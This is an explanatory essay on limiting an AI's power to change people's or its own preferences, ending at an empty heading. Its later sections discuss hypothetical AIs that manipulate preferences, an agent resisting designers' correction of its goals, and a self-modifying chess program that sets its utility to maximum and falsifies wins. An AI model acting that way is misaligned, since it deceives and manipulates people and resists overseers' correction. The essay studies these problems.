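# Requiring an AI to keep future preferences acceptable to present agents, and the problem of telling good preferences from bad

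## What would it mean for present agents to endorse future preferences?

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that acts on people's preferences can often change those preferences too. It can also change its own aims or build other systems with new aims. The endorsement criterion is a proposed limit on this power, under which an AI may bring about only those future preferences that present agents endorse. The proposal is part of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on the right values, and most of its vocabulary comes from decision theory and moral philosophy.

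For example, a tenant might complain to her household AI assistant that her flat is too small. The assistant could find her a larger one, or it could spend a few months making well-placed remarks about heating bills and the charm of small rooms until she no longer wants to move. Either way she ends up in a flat she likes, so a satisfaction survey at the end would not distinguish the two approaches. Under the endorsement criterion, the tenant as she was when she complained judges whether each approach is acceptable.

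### Basic terms

A preference is a ranking of possible outcomes that guides an agent's choices or judgements. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes preferences as subjective comparative evaluations. They are subjective because they belong to a person or group, and comparative because, unlike the word "good", they set one thing against another. If a tenant prefers the larger flat, that is a fact about her, and it does not imply that larger flats are better in any impersonal sense. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, use the word more widely, for any conscious or automatic mental process that produces a liking or disliking, including habits and emotional reactions. The criterion that future preferences be acceptable to present agents needs the narrower sense, because it works by comparing two outcomes.

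Philosophers disagree about whether a machine can have preferences. Some hold that preferences are states of mind, which machines lack. Others, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, identify preferences by their role in producing behaviour. The criterion can be applied on either view, because it requires only a ranking that guides what the system does.

A utility function is a preference written as numbers, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. If outcomes are certain, only the order of the numbers matters, so 10 and 4 carry the same information as 2 and 1. When outcomes are uncertain, the sizes of the gaps matter too, because the agent weights each outcome's number by its probability and compares the averages.

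People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how they should change. Franklin and colleagues use a separate term, "preference-change preferences", for views about how preferences form. Their example of a meta-preference is that of people who notice sexist or racist instincts in themselves and wish they did not have them. The tenant may have a milder one, a wish that she cared less about floor space.

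To endorse a preference, or a change in preference, is to approve of it by one's own standards. This differs from judging that the new preference is good. Value specification is the problem of finding a basis for that judgement, by stating what is worth wanting or having an AI learn it. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad divide alignment into the normative problem of which values an AI should have and the technical problem of how to make it act on them. They note that technical proposals often use "human preferences" as the answer to the normative problem and leave the meaning of that phrase to intuition.

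An endorsement rule is attractive because it seems to need no such answer in advance. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano describes two approaches in a comment on Yudkowsky's *Reflectively consistent degree of freedom* (2016), a page about features of an AI that it will not correct merely by becoming more capable. Designers can work out the right settings for those features and build them in, or they can build a system that defers to human judgement, including the judgement people would reach on reflection. Christiano thinks the second approach is more promising, and the endorsement criterion takes this approach.

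### The criterion

Let *p* be an agent's present preference and *q* the preference that would replace it. Let X be the outcome if the change happens and Y the outcome if it does not. The AI may change *p* into *q* only if *p* ranks X at least as high as Y. With *p*(X) for the number that *p* assigns to X, the condition is

*p*(X) ≥ *p*(Y).

The condition is necessary but not sufficient, because a designer can add further prohibitions. It does not depend on what is good or bad according to *q*, although *q* is the preference the agent will later have.

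Suppose the tenant's present ranking concerns only where she lives, and she gives the larger flat 10 and the small one 4. If the assistant made her contented, she would give the larger flat 6 and the small one 9. If the assistant leaves her alone, she has a 30% chance of finding a larger flat.

| What the assistant does | Score under *p* (now) | Score under *q* (if made content) |
|---|---|---|
| Finds her the larger flat | 10 | 6 |
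| Makes her content with the small flat | 4 | 9 |
| Leaves her alone | 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 4 = 5.8 | 0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 9 = 8.1 |

Making her content scores 4 by her present preferences, and leaving her alone scores 5.8, so the criterion forbids making her content. If the options were scored by *q* instead, the criterion would allow the change, because making her content would score 9 and leaving her alone 8.1.

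Much depends on what "if the change does not happen" means. The same question arises in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024), which defines influence relative to "natural reward evolution", the way a person's reward function would have developed had the system done nothing. (A reward function here scores each step of what happens, much as a utility function scores outcomes.) On that reading, Y may be a world in which the tenant grows fond of the small flat unaided. A stricter baseline would be the best thing the assistant could have done without changing her. The two baselines can give opposite verdicts. If the tenant had no chance of finding a larger flat but the assistant could find one, making her content with the small flat passes against inaction, because the scores tie at 4, but fails against the assistant's best alternative,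 4 to 10.

Ties pass because the condition is "at least as high". But if *p* does not rank X against Y at all, X does not rank at least as high as Y, so the rule as stated blocks the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. Some gaps like this close with more information or thought, others could close in several ways, and some never close. Counting gaps as ties would make the rule far more permissive.

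The criterion also allows some changes in preference. In a discussion under the post *The problem of pseudofriendliness*, one participant says that building a safe AI means preserving human preference. Another replies that people often change their preferences in response to experience and argument, and even seek out experiences likely to change them. They disagree partly because the first uses "preference" to mean what a person would want after unlimited reflection. Still, the changes the second describes are ordinary, and the criterion can allow them. For example, an assistant may help the tenant acquire a taste for opera if she now ranks the resulting life at least as high as the life without it.

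### Approval by a meta-preference is something else

Ranking the outcome with the change at least as high is different from approving of having the new preference, though the two are easy to confuse. In the example of the flat, she can do either without the other.

Suppose the tenant thinks her craving for space is vanity and would be glad to lose it. The assistant's months of soothing remarks then fit her meta-preference, but they still score worse on her ranking of homes, 4 against 5.8, because she would end up in the small flat with no prospect of leaving it. The criterion therefore rules out a change that is desirable according to her meta-preference.

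Suppose the assistant could make her crave space much more, so that she takes extra shifts, saves a deposit and moves. That outcome scores 10 on her present ranking of homes, so the criterion permits it. But she may be appalled at the thought of becoming someone who lies awake worrying about the size of her home.

The disagreement depends on how much *p* contains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes partial preferences, which concern one aspect of a choice, from total preferences, which take everything into account. A ranking of homes by size is partial. If *p* were the tenant's total preference, the outcomes in it would include what sort of person she becomes, and her dislike of vanity would already affect how she ranks them. But she may dislike her vanity a little and want the larger flat a lot, so the flat could still outweigh the dislike. Franklin and colleagues say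 in a footnote that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong first-order preference, which is about the world rather than about preferences. So even a rule based on total preferences can allow a change that one of the person's meta-preferences opposes.

### What the criterion leaves open

The formula has one *p* and one *q* but does not specify whose they are. The preferences that change may be a person's, as in the example of the flat. They may also be the AI's own, if it can rewrite its objectives, or those of a successor it builds. Someone else can judge the change, as when people judge a proposed change in an AI's aims. Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* surveys a philosophical literature that mostly covers the case where the judge is also the one who changes, and how such a person can rationally choose a course of action when her own preferences might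 change along the way.

An endorsement rule also has to define what counts as a change in preferences. If the tenant learns that the larger flat is above a nightclub, she will stop wanting it, but her views on space and sleep may be unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes models in which preferences change because beliefs change from models in which the basic evaluations change. A rule that treated both kinds of change alike would require her approval before anyone told her about the nightclub.

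Endorsement also depends on when the judge exists. Under anchored endorsement, one fixed starting group judges all later preferences. Under stepwise endorsement, each generation, or each successive self, judges only the next one. Let *p*₀, *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the successive preferences, and let Xₖ and Yₖ be the outcomes with and without the change from *p*ₖ to the one after it. The anchored rule requires *p*₀(Xₖ) ≥ *p*₀(Yₖ) for every *k*. The stepwise rule requires *p*ₖ(Xₖ) ≥ *p*ₖ(Yₖ). The rules agree about the first change but can disagree about any later one. For example, a sociable tenant might welcome a taste for quiet because she would sleep better. Her quieter self might then welcome a taste for solitude, which her sociable self would have ranked last. The stepwise rule allows this second change, but the anchored rule forbids it.

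Rough forms of both versions appear in an online discussion of why an AI told to satisfy preferences should not just make people easier to satisfy. Dai, in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, considers a utility function that adds up the utilities of everyone who existed at one moment, T0, and applies their preferences to the whole future. This is an anchored standard, but Dai's AI maximises it, whereas the criterion only rules things out. A commenter suggests that the AI base each decision on people's current utilities and ignore how the decision would change them. It would decide whether to industrialise a tribe by what the tribe wants now, and afterwards go by what the industrialised tribe wants. This is close to the stepwise version, but the commenter conceded in the same thread that it did not work as hoped. The comment closest to the criterion itself is that fitting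 people's preferences to the universe is possible "only to the extent people currently prefer being changed".

The condition *p*(X) ≥ *p*(Y) applies to the resulting world, but a different rule could have present agents judge the new preference itself, or how it arose. Suppose the assistant can make the tenant content either through long, open conversation or through sounds it plays while she sleeps, and she ends up with the same feelings in the same flat either way. If her ranking covers only where she lives, the criterion gives the same result for both methods. Franklin and colleagues hold that the process matters even when the person wants to have the resulting preferences.

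Finally, there may be several judges. If the tenant shares the flat with a brother who likes it small, their verdicts have to be combined. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists the usual ways of handling such conflicts: add up scores on one scale, treat opposed preferences as cancelling out, go with the majority, weigh things intuitively, or get somebody to modify a preference. Modifying a preference is awkward here because that change would itself need endorsement. It is simpler to give each judge a veto, so that the change goes ahead only if no judge ranks it below the alternative.

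Carroll and colleagues define a strong form of veto called "unambiguous desirability". A policy, meaning a complete plan of what the AI does in each situation, has this property if every reward function gives it at least as high an expected total as doing nothing. This gives a veto to many more judges than the criterion does, because it includes every reward function the person could come to have under some policy. In the table above, the present tenant vetoes being made content, which scores 4 against 5.8 for doing nothing. The contented tenant, who does not exist yet and may never exist, vetoes the larger flat, which scores 6 against 8.1 for doing nothing. The assistant may therefore do neither, and inaction is also the only policy that passes in some of the paper's own examples.

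### Reflective consistency

Writers on AI often discuss endorsing future preferences together with reflective consistency. An agent is reflectively consistent if it would approve of building successors that decide as it does. Yudkowsky's *Reflective stability* gives the example of a satisficer, an agent that accepts any action whose expected utility reaches a set level. It approves of building another satisficer, since the result will be good enough, and for the same reason it may also approve of building a maximiser, which always takes the best action available. It therefore lacks the stronger property of reflective stability, which requires that an agent build only successors that think as it does in the relevant respect. A paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that values only the number of paperclips, is reflectively stable with regard to its goal.

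Reflective consistency is a property of an agent, while the endorsement criterion is a rule about what an agent may bring about. The two are similar when an AI is judging changes to itself, as with Yudkowsky's Gandhi, who refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In other cases, an agent can satisfy one without the other. The paperclip maximiser is reflectively consistent because it approves of successors like itself, but it would make people love paperclips if that raised output, whether or not they now endorse the change. An assistant that obeys the criterion may, in turn, fail to be reflectively consistent. If a tenant is tired of her assistant, she may prefer a future without a second one just like it, and the rule then forbids the assistant from building one.

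## Why not let the AI satisfy whatever preferences exist?

The endorsement criterion limits an AI that already has some other task. A simpler proposal is to make satisfying preferences the AI's only task. The moral theory behind this proposal is preference utilitarianism, which holds that the best action is the one that produces the greatest total satisfaction of preferences. An AI built on this theory would seem to need no account of what is worth wanting, because it would try to satisfy whatever preferences people already have.

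In May 2007 a user called DanielLC asked on Felicifia, a forum for utilitarians, whether, if the aim is to make preferences and the universe coincide, "wouldn't it be much easier to change peoples' preferences than ..." Yudkowsky gave a similar warning in *Mirrors and Paintings* (2008). He argued that programmers cannot tell an AI that whatever certain humans desire is right. Wanting something does not make it right, and an AI with that instruction will reprogram people to want things that are easy to supply in great quantity. It can do this because the instruction refers to the contents of people's brains, which a capable AI can alter. Dai took up DanielLC's question in 2010 in *The Preference Utilitarian’s Time Inconsistency Problem*.

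### Three ways of counting people

Dai was not a utilitarian himself, but he wanted to see the theory in its most coherent form, so he compared three utility functions. Each scores a world-history *w*, meaning everything that ever happens in one possible course of events, by adding up how good *w* is according to certain people. They differ in whom they include:

- *U* includes everyone who exists at any time in *w*.
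- *U*′ includes everyone alive when the AI makes its decision.
- *U*″ includes everyone alive at one fixed time, T0.

Under *U*, the AI's actions affect who is in the sum. Dai pointed out that such an AI might kill everyone now alive and create new people who are easier to please. The dead would stay in the sum because they existed in *w*, but enough contented newcomers would outweigh their losses. If two people lose 10 points each by dying and twenty newcomers score 10 each, the sum rises by 180 points.

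Dai's other worry about *U* was that the AI might persuade people to be more satisfied with the universe as it is. Someone who changes her mind has two rankings over one history, and formal models of changing rewards need a rule for choosing between them. Dai's definition leaves this choice open, but if her later ranking counts, persuasion raises the total.

*U*′ removes both incentives because it counts only the preferences that people have when the AI makes its decision. The preferences of people who arrive later don't count, and neither do new preferences that existing people acquire. But *U*′ is time-inconsistent, meaning the standard the AI uses today can conflict with the one it will use later.

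Suppose Ann and Ben are the only people alive, and the AI must turn a valley into either a forest or a city. It cannot start work for thirty years, and by then there will be three children with different tastes.

| | Ann | Ben | Each child | Ann and Ben together | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest | 10 | 10 | 3 | 20 | 29 |
| City | 4 | 4 | 10 | 8 | 38 |

Today *U*′ includes two people's preferences and is higher for the forest (20) than for the city (8). In thirty years it will include five people's preferences and be higher for the city (38) than for the forest (29), so an AI that doesn't modify itself will build the city. By today's function, that outcome is worth only 8. If the AI rewrites itself now so that it always uses Ann and Ben's present preferences, it will plant the forest, which is worth 20. The rewrite gains 12 points by the AI's present standard, so an AI able to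 modify itself would make it.

The rewritten AI uses *U*″, with T0 as the moment of the rewrite, and is reflectively consistent because it would approve of successors that use the same function. Dai still doubted the result, asking whether the people who happen to be alive at some arbitrary time should shape the whole future of the universe. He presumed that a utilitarian would say no. In the example, T0 has no moral significance. If the designers had switched the AI on a generation later, it would have fixed the preferences of all five people and built the city. The AI thus locks in the preferences of whoever is alive at T0, even though no designer chose that outcome.

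### What present people already want for the future

Some readers saw nothing wrong with *U*″. In the comments on *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, wedrifid answered "Yes" when Dai asked whether the outcome was right. He argued that many people alive today have altruistic preferences, which can cover people who do not exist yet. Another commenter, Kutta, made the same point in terms of coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Kutta wrote that this volition already includes anything that ought to count, and that adding outside considerations would be as arbitrary as adding the goals of a random paperclip-making AI.

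We can use the forest and the city to calculate how much altruism this reply needs. Let Ann and Ben each add to their own score a fraction *c* of every child's score. The forest is then worth 10 + 9*c* to each of them and the city 4 + 30*c*, so the city wins once *c* exceeds 2/7, or about 0.29. At *c* = 0.5, their combined scores are 29 for the forest and 38 for the city, the same as the original totals for all five people. So if Ann and Ben care enough about the children, keeping their preferences fixed does the children no harm.

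If *c* is 0.1, though, the forest takes priority and the children have no recourse. Ann and Ben might also care about the children in a different way, by wanting them to grow up loving forests, as many parents want their children to share their religion. A *U*″ AI would then have a reason to shape the children's tastes, but not Ann's or Ben's. The reply is therefore only as good as the first generation's preferences, which is an odd thing for a preference utilitarian to depend on.

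Mitchell Porter objected to an earlier step in Dai's argument. He wrote that an AI would have to be badly programmed to rewrite *U*′ as *U*″, because the two functions score the same future differently. The phrase "current utility function" is ambiguous when the function changes with time. An AI might judge the whole future by the function in force today, as Dai assumed, or it might judge each year by the function in force that year. On the second reading, the year of construction has five people, the city scores 38, and fixing Ann and Ben's preferences would lower the AI's score by 9 points, so it would have no reason to rewrite itself.

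An anonymous reply pointed out that the AI would then be considering people who do not exist yet, whom *U*′ was supposed to exclude. Porter's reading also brings back the incentive to change people's preferences, although it removes the incentive to rewrite the AI. An AI that expects to go by the preferences of the year of construction gains by changing what those preferences will be. If it persuades Ann and Ben to score the city at 10, the total rises from 38 to 50.

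### Ignoring the effect on preferences

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed going by people's current utilities and ignoring how a decision would change them, as with the industrialised tribe. He called this a simple hack and added a large penalty for deaths. It fails in the same way as *U*′. As Justin Shovelain asked in the comments on Dai's post, what would stop the AI from immediately changing itself to care only about people's current utility functions?

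Armstrong answered that an earlier version had worked reasonably well for one-shot oracles, which are AIs that answer a question and then stop. This makes sense because such an AI makes no later decisions that could conflict with its present function. The problem arises when an AI keeps acting while people change.

A user called arbimote found another gap. Suppose Ann has an accident and the AI can save her life by freezing her body until medicine improves. Her wishes count when the AI decides whether to freeze her. Once frozen, she has no current utility function, so only Ben's wishes count from the next decision onwards. The penalty for deaths may not help, because it is unclear whether she has died. A rule that ignores the AI's effects on preferences also does not prevent those effects. Arbimote added that satisfying someone's preferences may unavoidably change them, in ways she cannot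 foresee and the AI cannot explain to her.

Christian Szegedy wanted firmer limits and suggested ranking choices first by how immoral they are and only then by total preference, so that no amount of convenience could justify a killing. Nick Tarleton replied that in any realistic case, tiny differences in the probability of killing someone would then override everything else, whereas people accept some risk of death just to drive to the shops. Szegedy also proposed that an AI should never decide whether to create new agents, and that existing moral agents should share that decision. This would stop the AI from filling the world with new agents who are easy to satisfy, but the AI could still persuade existing people to change their preferences.

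### Weighting people by what they bring to a deal

Dai suggested looking to the economist Robin Hanson, whose approach tries to account for everyone's preferences, including those of the dead, of future people and of people who could exist but never will. Dai's difficulty was how to weight these preferences. A user called RobinZ pointed out under the post that if the AI gives equal weight to every logically possible utility function, the sum is zero for every history, because every function has an opposite with the signs reversed. Dai agreed, and said he had asked the question to show that Hanson's approach was incomplete.

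Hanson thought this made the rule impotent but not wrong. He wrote that, to break the tie, one would prefer to create the creatures that existing creatures would like to exist, and then satisfy them. This is close to an endorsement rule for new people. If Ann and Ben want children who love the forest, an AI following Hanson's suggestion would aim for such children, and the forest would then score 50.

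Hanson called his general view "dealism". It holds that a moral rule implements an implicit deal, and the question is how many parties the deal includes. At one extreme, a dictator enforces his own passing preferences. At the other, every creature that could ever exist has a say. Hanson warned that anything short of the second extreme may be a slippery slope. The builders of an AI might first leave out possible creatures, then future ones, then animals, then people who do not share their values, until only they and their friends remain. This is a fair challenge to anyone who picks a T0, because a date does not explain why the people on one side of it count and the others do not.

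Dai asked why a deal would give any weight to animals, which have little to offer in return. Hanson answered that deals can be lopsided, and that creatures also get weight because others with something to offer care about them. The user mattnewport thought this sounded more like "might is right" than utilitarianism. Another user, denisbider, argued that once an all-powerful AI exists, nobody has anything to offer it or threaten it with, so every past, present and potential creature should count the same. On Dai's reading, if Hanson programmed the AI, people's weights would instead depend on how much they had helped him build it, and on how much those helpers cared about everyone else.

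This leads back to wedrifid's argument, because the three children in the valley can offer nothing before they exist. Any weight they get in a deal made now comes from how much Ann and Ben care about them.

### When changing preferences seems right

Hal Finney, a programmer, questioned the assumption behind all of this, that an AI does something wrong when it changes people to suit the world. He wrote under Dai's post that there are probably strong limits to how far anyone can persuade a human being, so the result would not be a disaster, and that there is a long tradition of advice about learning to enjoy life as you find it. Dai replied that if persuasion did have such limits, the AI would modify people physically instead. He also imagined an AI that is not clever enough to persuade anyone, so it builds a cleverer one for advice. The second AI makes the first perfectly satisfied with the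 way things are, both shut down, and humanity stays as it was. Dai took this as a sign that the original function was not reflectively consistent.

The traditional advice is also often about feelings rather than preferences. When another commenter said he would find it fairly satisfactory to become more content with the universe as it is, Tarleton pointed out that preferences and emotions are distinct in principle. Ann could become much more cheerful about living in a city and still prefer the forest.

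A more careful defence of changing preferences comes from philosophy. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, counts a preference as satisfied if what the person prefers is in fact the case, whether or not she knows it or feels anything. Preference utilitarianism, so understood, is neutral between changing the world and changing the preference. Most utilitarians assume that only the first is acceptable, and Zinke thinks they are mistaken. She gives two cases:

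- A teenage daughter longs to be a pop star but has a terrible voice, and no amount of singing lessons will help. Her parents would do well to interest her in painting or sport, or perhaps in punk.
- A couple planning their honeymoon want to go together, but one prefers the sea and the other the mountains, and they can afford only one trip. A friend who wants both of them satisfied should try to change somebody's mind.

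Zinke argues that meta-preferences would not stop a utilitarian who counts only total satisfaction from changing people's preferences. Suppose the daughter wants to be a pop star and also wants nobody to talk her out of it. On this view, her parents should change the higher preference first, and then they violate nothing when they change the lower one. If there is no highest preference, they should change all the relevant ones at once. Zinke allows that this might not work on a preference against interference with that very preference, but other satisfactions could still outweigh it.

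Her reply shows that meta-preferences give little protection against an AI that maximises satisfaction, because it can adjust them too. An anchored endorsement rule avoids this problem because it tests both changes against the daughter's original preferences, whichever her parents make first.

Zinke accepts that her view goes too far without a limit. She imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes all of a person's unsatisfied preferences and gives that person the strongest possible preference for whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, the person will passionately want it to be even. Plugging everyone in would maximize total satisfaction, so a utilitarian who is neutral between satisfying existing preferences and changing them would have a duty to do it. To avoid this, Zinke considers a Preference Principle, under which one satisfies people's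 actual preferences first and changes them only if satisfying them is impossible.

The endorsement criterion gives much the same results as this principle if its baseline is the best the AI could do without changing anyone's preferences. The AI may then reconcile Ann to the city only if it cannot plant the forest. The daughter's parents may steer her towards painting if she loses nothing by her own standards, but not if she would rather keep trying and failing.

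Zinke doubts, however, that a preference utilitarian can justify the principle. Nothing in the aim of maximising satisfaction explains why the preferences people already have should come first. The natural explanations appeal to values other than preference satisfaction, such as a person's autonomy, her identity, or her authorship of her own preferences. The doubt seems right, and it also applies to the criterion, which gives present preferences priority without deriving that priority from the goal of satisfying preferences.

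*Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires* recounts John Rawls's charge that the theory would have people abandon attachments and loyalties whenever new ones promised more satisfaction overall. The political theorist Brian Barry replied that what is good is the satisfaction of the wants a person actually has. This fits most people's intuitions about the machine, but it still requires a choice between *U*′ and *U*″. After an hour in the machine, the wants a person actually has are the ones it gave her, so Barry's formula has to specify the time at which the wants are held.

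### Whether a new satisfied preference adds any value

Another way to weaken the incentive is to deny that satisfied preferences are worth creating. *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (Fehige 1998) defends "antifrustrationism", the view that, other things being equal, a satisfied preference and no preference at all are equally good. On this view, it is bad if someone wants a forest and does not get one, but creating a person who wants a forest and then supplying it adds no value.

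We can test this on the valley by treating a score of 10 as complete satisfaction and each person's frustration as 10 minus their score. The AI now tries to minimize total frustration, measured for the moment by the preferences people end up with.

| Outcome | Total satisfaction | Total frustration |
|---|---|---|
| Forest, no children | 20 | 0 |
| Forest, three children | 29 | 21 |
| City, three children | 38 | 12 |
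| City, three children and twenty new city-lovers | 238 | 12 |
| City, three children, Ann and Ben made to love it | 50 | 0 |

An AI that maximises satisfaction would choose the twenty city-lovers, who add 200 points. For an AI that minimises frustration, they make no difference, since the total is 12 with or without them. So Fehige's doctrine removes the incentive to create easily satisfied agents for the sake of their satisfaction. It also removes the reason to kill people and replace them with contented ones, because the replacements' satisfaction would not offset the loss.

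The AI still has an incentive to change existing people. Making Ann and Ben love the city reduces frustration from 12 to 0, which ties for the best result in the table. Whether this is a real improvement depends on whether the preference they gave up still counts. The doctrine compares a satisfied preference with one that never existed, but Ann's wish for a forest did exist. If the AI still counts that wish after she has lost it, the converted city has a frustration of 12, the same as the unconverted one, and the AI gains nothing by converting her.

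A stronger conclusion follows from related views that *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* calls "preference-affecting". On these views, satisfying existing preferences is good, but creating new satisfied preferences is neutral in itself. Manipulating someone's attitudes can also be worse for her, even if it leaves her with more satisfied preferences.

Keeping old wishes in the sum does not address the other outcome with a score of 0, the forest without children. Every child who might be born could be disappointed about something, and under antifrustrationism a child's satisfied preferences don't make up for that. An AI that minimised frustration would therefore have a reason to prevent the children from being born, unless Ann and Ben wanted children so much that their disappointment at having none would outweigh the children's.

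## Does an AI that preserves its own preferences preserve good ones?

In the valley, the AI fixed Ann and Ben's preferences in place because the rewrite scored well by the AI's existing standard. An AI that can edit its own goals faces a similar choice with every edit. If it applies the endorsement criterion to itself, *p* is its present goal, *q* is the goal it might adopt, and the AI is the only judge.

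### Gandhi's pill and the paperclip maximiser

*Consequentialist preferences are reflectively stable by default*, an article on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, gives the usual reason for expecting such an AI to keep its goal. In its example, Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. He predicts that he would murder people if he took it, and he judges that future by what he cares about now. His later self would be happy with the killings, but that gives the present Gandhi no reason to bring them about.

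This reasoning does not depend on Gandhi's goal being good. A paperclip maximiser that considers deleting its interest in paperclips predicts that its future self would make fewer of them, and it refuses for the same reason.

Suppose the maximiser will make 100 paperclips if it keeps its goal. If it switches to valuing only staples, it will make 10 paperclips before the change takes effect and 1,000 staples afterwards. Keeping the goal scores 100 by its current goal and switching scores 10, so it refuses to switch. But an agent could score each future by the goal it would have in that future. Switching would then score 1,000 and keeping the goal would score 100, so it would accept. The Gandhi argument therefore works only for agents that judge the future by their current goal.

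Arbital also distinguishes wanting to keep a goal from succeeding in keeping it. An AI will want to keep its goal if it chooses actions by their outcomes and understands how its code affects the world. To succeed, it must also be skilled at self-modification or cautious enough not to modify itself, because a clumsy upgrade could damage the goal.

Yudkowsky uses the term "reflectively consistent degree of freedom" for a feature of a self-modifying AI that could be set in several ways, where the AI would choose to keep whichever setting it has. The main example is the utility function. An AI that misunderstands general relativity, loses at poker or crashes on seeing a picture of a dolphin has a reason to fix these faults, because they interfere with nearly any goal it might have. An AI that wants paperclips instead of human flourishing has no such reason to change what it wants, because wanting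 paperclips doesn't interfere with making them. Yudkowsky thinks the same holds for an AI's decision theory and for its priors, the probabilities it starts from before seeing any evidence.

The paperclip maximiser, a staple maximiser and Gandhi would each approve of their own preferences and reject those of the other two, so we can't use self-approval to judge which of them has good preferences.

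Christiano's preferred solution was an AI that defers to people's judgement about such settings. Someone replied in the same discussion that this might only move the problem into the AI's model of people. An AI that learns to predict what people approve of might settle on a simple rule that fits nearly all their judgements, such as adding up everyone's welfare. The rule could fail in a case like Pascal's mugging, where a stranger promises an astronomically large benefit for a small payment, and the size of the promised benefit outweighs its tiny probability. Christiano was not convinced. He thought the robustness an AI needs for more ordinary reasons would already rule out many of the strange cases.

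### Three ways of scoring the future

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned the stability argument into theorems. At each step, their agent takes an action that both does something in the world and selects the policy or utility function the agent will have at the next step. The environment then returns an observation. A utility function *u* scores each step between 0 and 1, and the agent adds up the scores, multiplying each by a factor γ (less than 1) once for every step of delay.

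An agent that can change itself has to settle which utility function scores the future, and how it expects its future self to act. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent:

- A hedonistic agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then.
- An ignorant agent uses its present utility function, but predicts that it will go on choosing as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
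- A realistic agent uses its present utility function and predicts that its future self will follow the new policy.

For a realistic agent, the value of an action *a*ₜ is

*Q*(*a*ₜ) = E[*u*ₜ + γ*V*ₜ(πₜ₊₁)],

where E is the expected value, πₜ₊₁ is the policy that the action installs, and *V*ₜ(πₜ₊₁) is the value, still by *u*ₜ, of everything that policy will go on to do. The three agents treat the offer of staples differently:

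| Agent | Value of keeping the goal | Value of switching | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 100 | 10 | Keeps it |
| Hedonistic | 100 | 1,000 | Switches |
| Ignorant | 100 | 100 | Either |

The ignorant agent expects to go on making paperclips even after it stops wanting them, so it sees no difference. If it happens to switch, it gets 10.

A hedonistic agent can get even more utility than staples would give it. The first theorem shows that this agent's optimal choice is to adopt a utility function that returns 1 whatever happens. Its total is then 1/(1 − γ), the maximum (10 if γ is 0.9). The paper's example is a chess program that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to set its own utility to 1. The program no longer needs to win, but it may now try to stop anyone from changing the setting back.

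By the second theorem, an ignorant agent gives the same value to two policies that differ only in one self-modification, so it may wreck itself by accident.

According to the third theorem, if a realistic agent's first policy is optimal, every policy it later adopts will also choose actions that are optimal by its original utility function, *u*₁. The proof goes one step at a time. The agent gives every observation a nonzero probability, so installing a successor that would act worse by *u*₁ after even one observation has a lower expected value than keeping the present policy. An optimal agent would therefore not install it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had reached a similar result for an agent that modifies itself only when this strictly increases its expected utility. Everitt and colleagues dropped that requirement, so their result holds however the agent breaks ties.

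The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification will do, and that its beliefs and utility function depend on events in the world and not on the modifications. It leaves out changes that others make to the agent. It also covers only situations the agent reaches, so a later policy might still prescribe bad actions in situations that never arise. It does not rule out the chess program tampering with the board software so that it reports false wins, which is a form of wireheading.

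A realistic agent satisfies the endorsement criterion at every step. Anchored and stepwise endorsement agree about what it does, because each later self still acts as the first one would want. But these results are relative to *u*₁, the original utility function. Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by *u*₁ and call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological". They add that safety against self-modification is little comfort if *u*₁ is bad. If *u*₁ counts paperclips, the theorem guarantees that the agent will keep pursuing paperclips.

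They also list some drawbacks of this stability. If the designers got *u*₁ wrong, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. It may also stop trying out actions to learn about the world if doing so lowers its expected score. And if its utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people value, it will want to modify itself so that it stops learning.

### Whether it is irrational to drop a goal

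Some philosophers doubt that rationality requires even this much stability. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that an agent that abandons a goal does not thereby fail to take the means to its ends, because the goal is no longer one of its ends.

In a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic simplified one of the paper's examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days. Unless she presses a button on the first day, she will lose this goal overnight and never finish. She knows this and doesn't press it. On the paper's view, she is never irrational, because she paints on the first day, while she has the goal, and stops only after losing it.

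The critic replied that she is irrational at the moment she decides not to press the button, because she still wants a blue wall then and keeping that goal is a necessary means to getting one. Another commenter thought the paper was in effect describing the hedonistic agents of Everitt and colleagues. Southan answered that the paper claims only that AIs would not be irrational if they changed their goals, and doesn't predict that they will.

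The critic seems right about an agent that scores the whole future by its present goal, since pressing the button is part of that agent's job, just as buying paint is. But having a goal does not by itself determine how an agent scores the time after it loses that goal. Everitt and colleagues assume an answer when they define a realistic agent. Southan also accepted that an AI might preserve its goals for other reasons, for example because people had built it to care about things much as humans do.

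Agents with several goals pose a further difficulty. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out that even if survival helps with one of an agent's goals, it may not help with the whole set. The same is true of preserving a goal. If an AI gives 1 point to each paperclip and 200 points to its engineers being satisfied with its design, it may give up its interest in paperclips to please them, scoring 210 instead of 100. Its present preferences, taken together, favour changing one of its goals.

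### When the AI is still learning what to value

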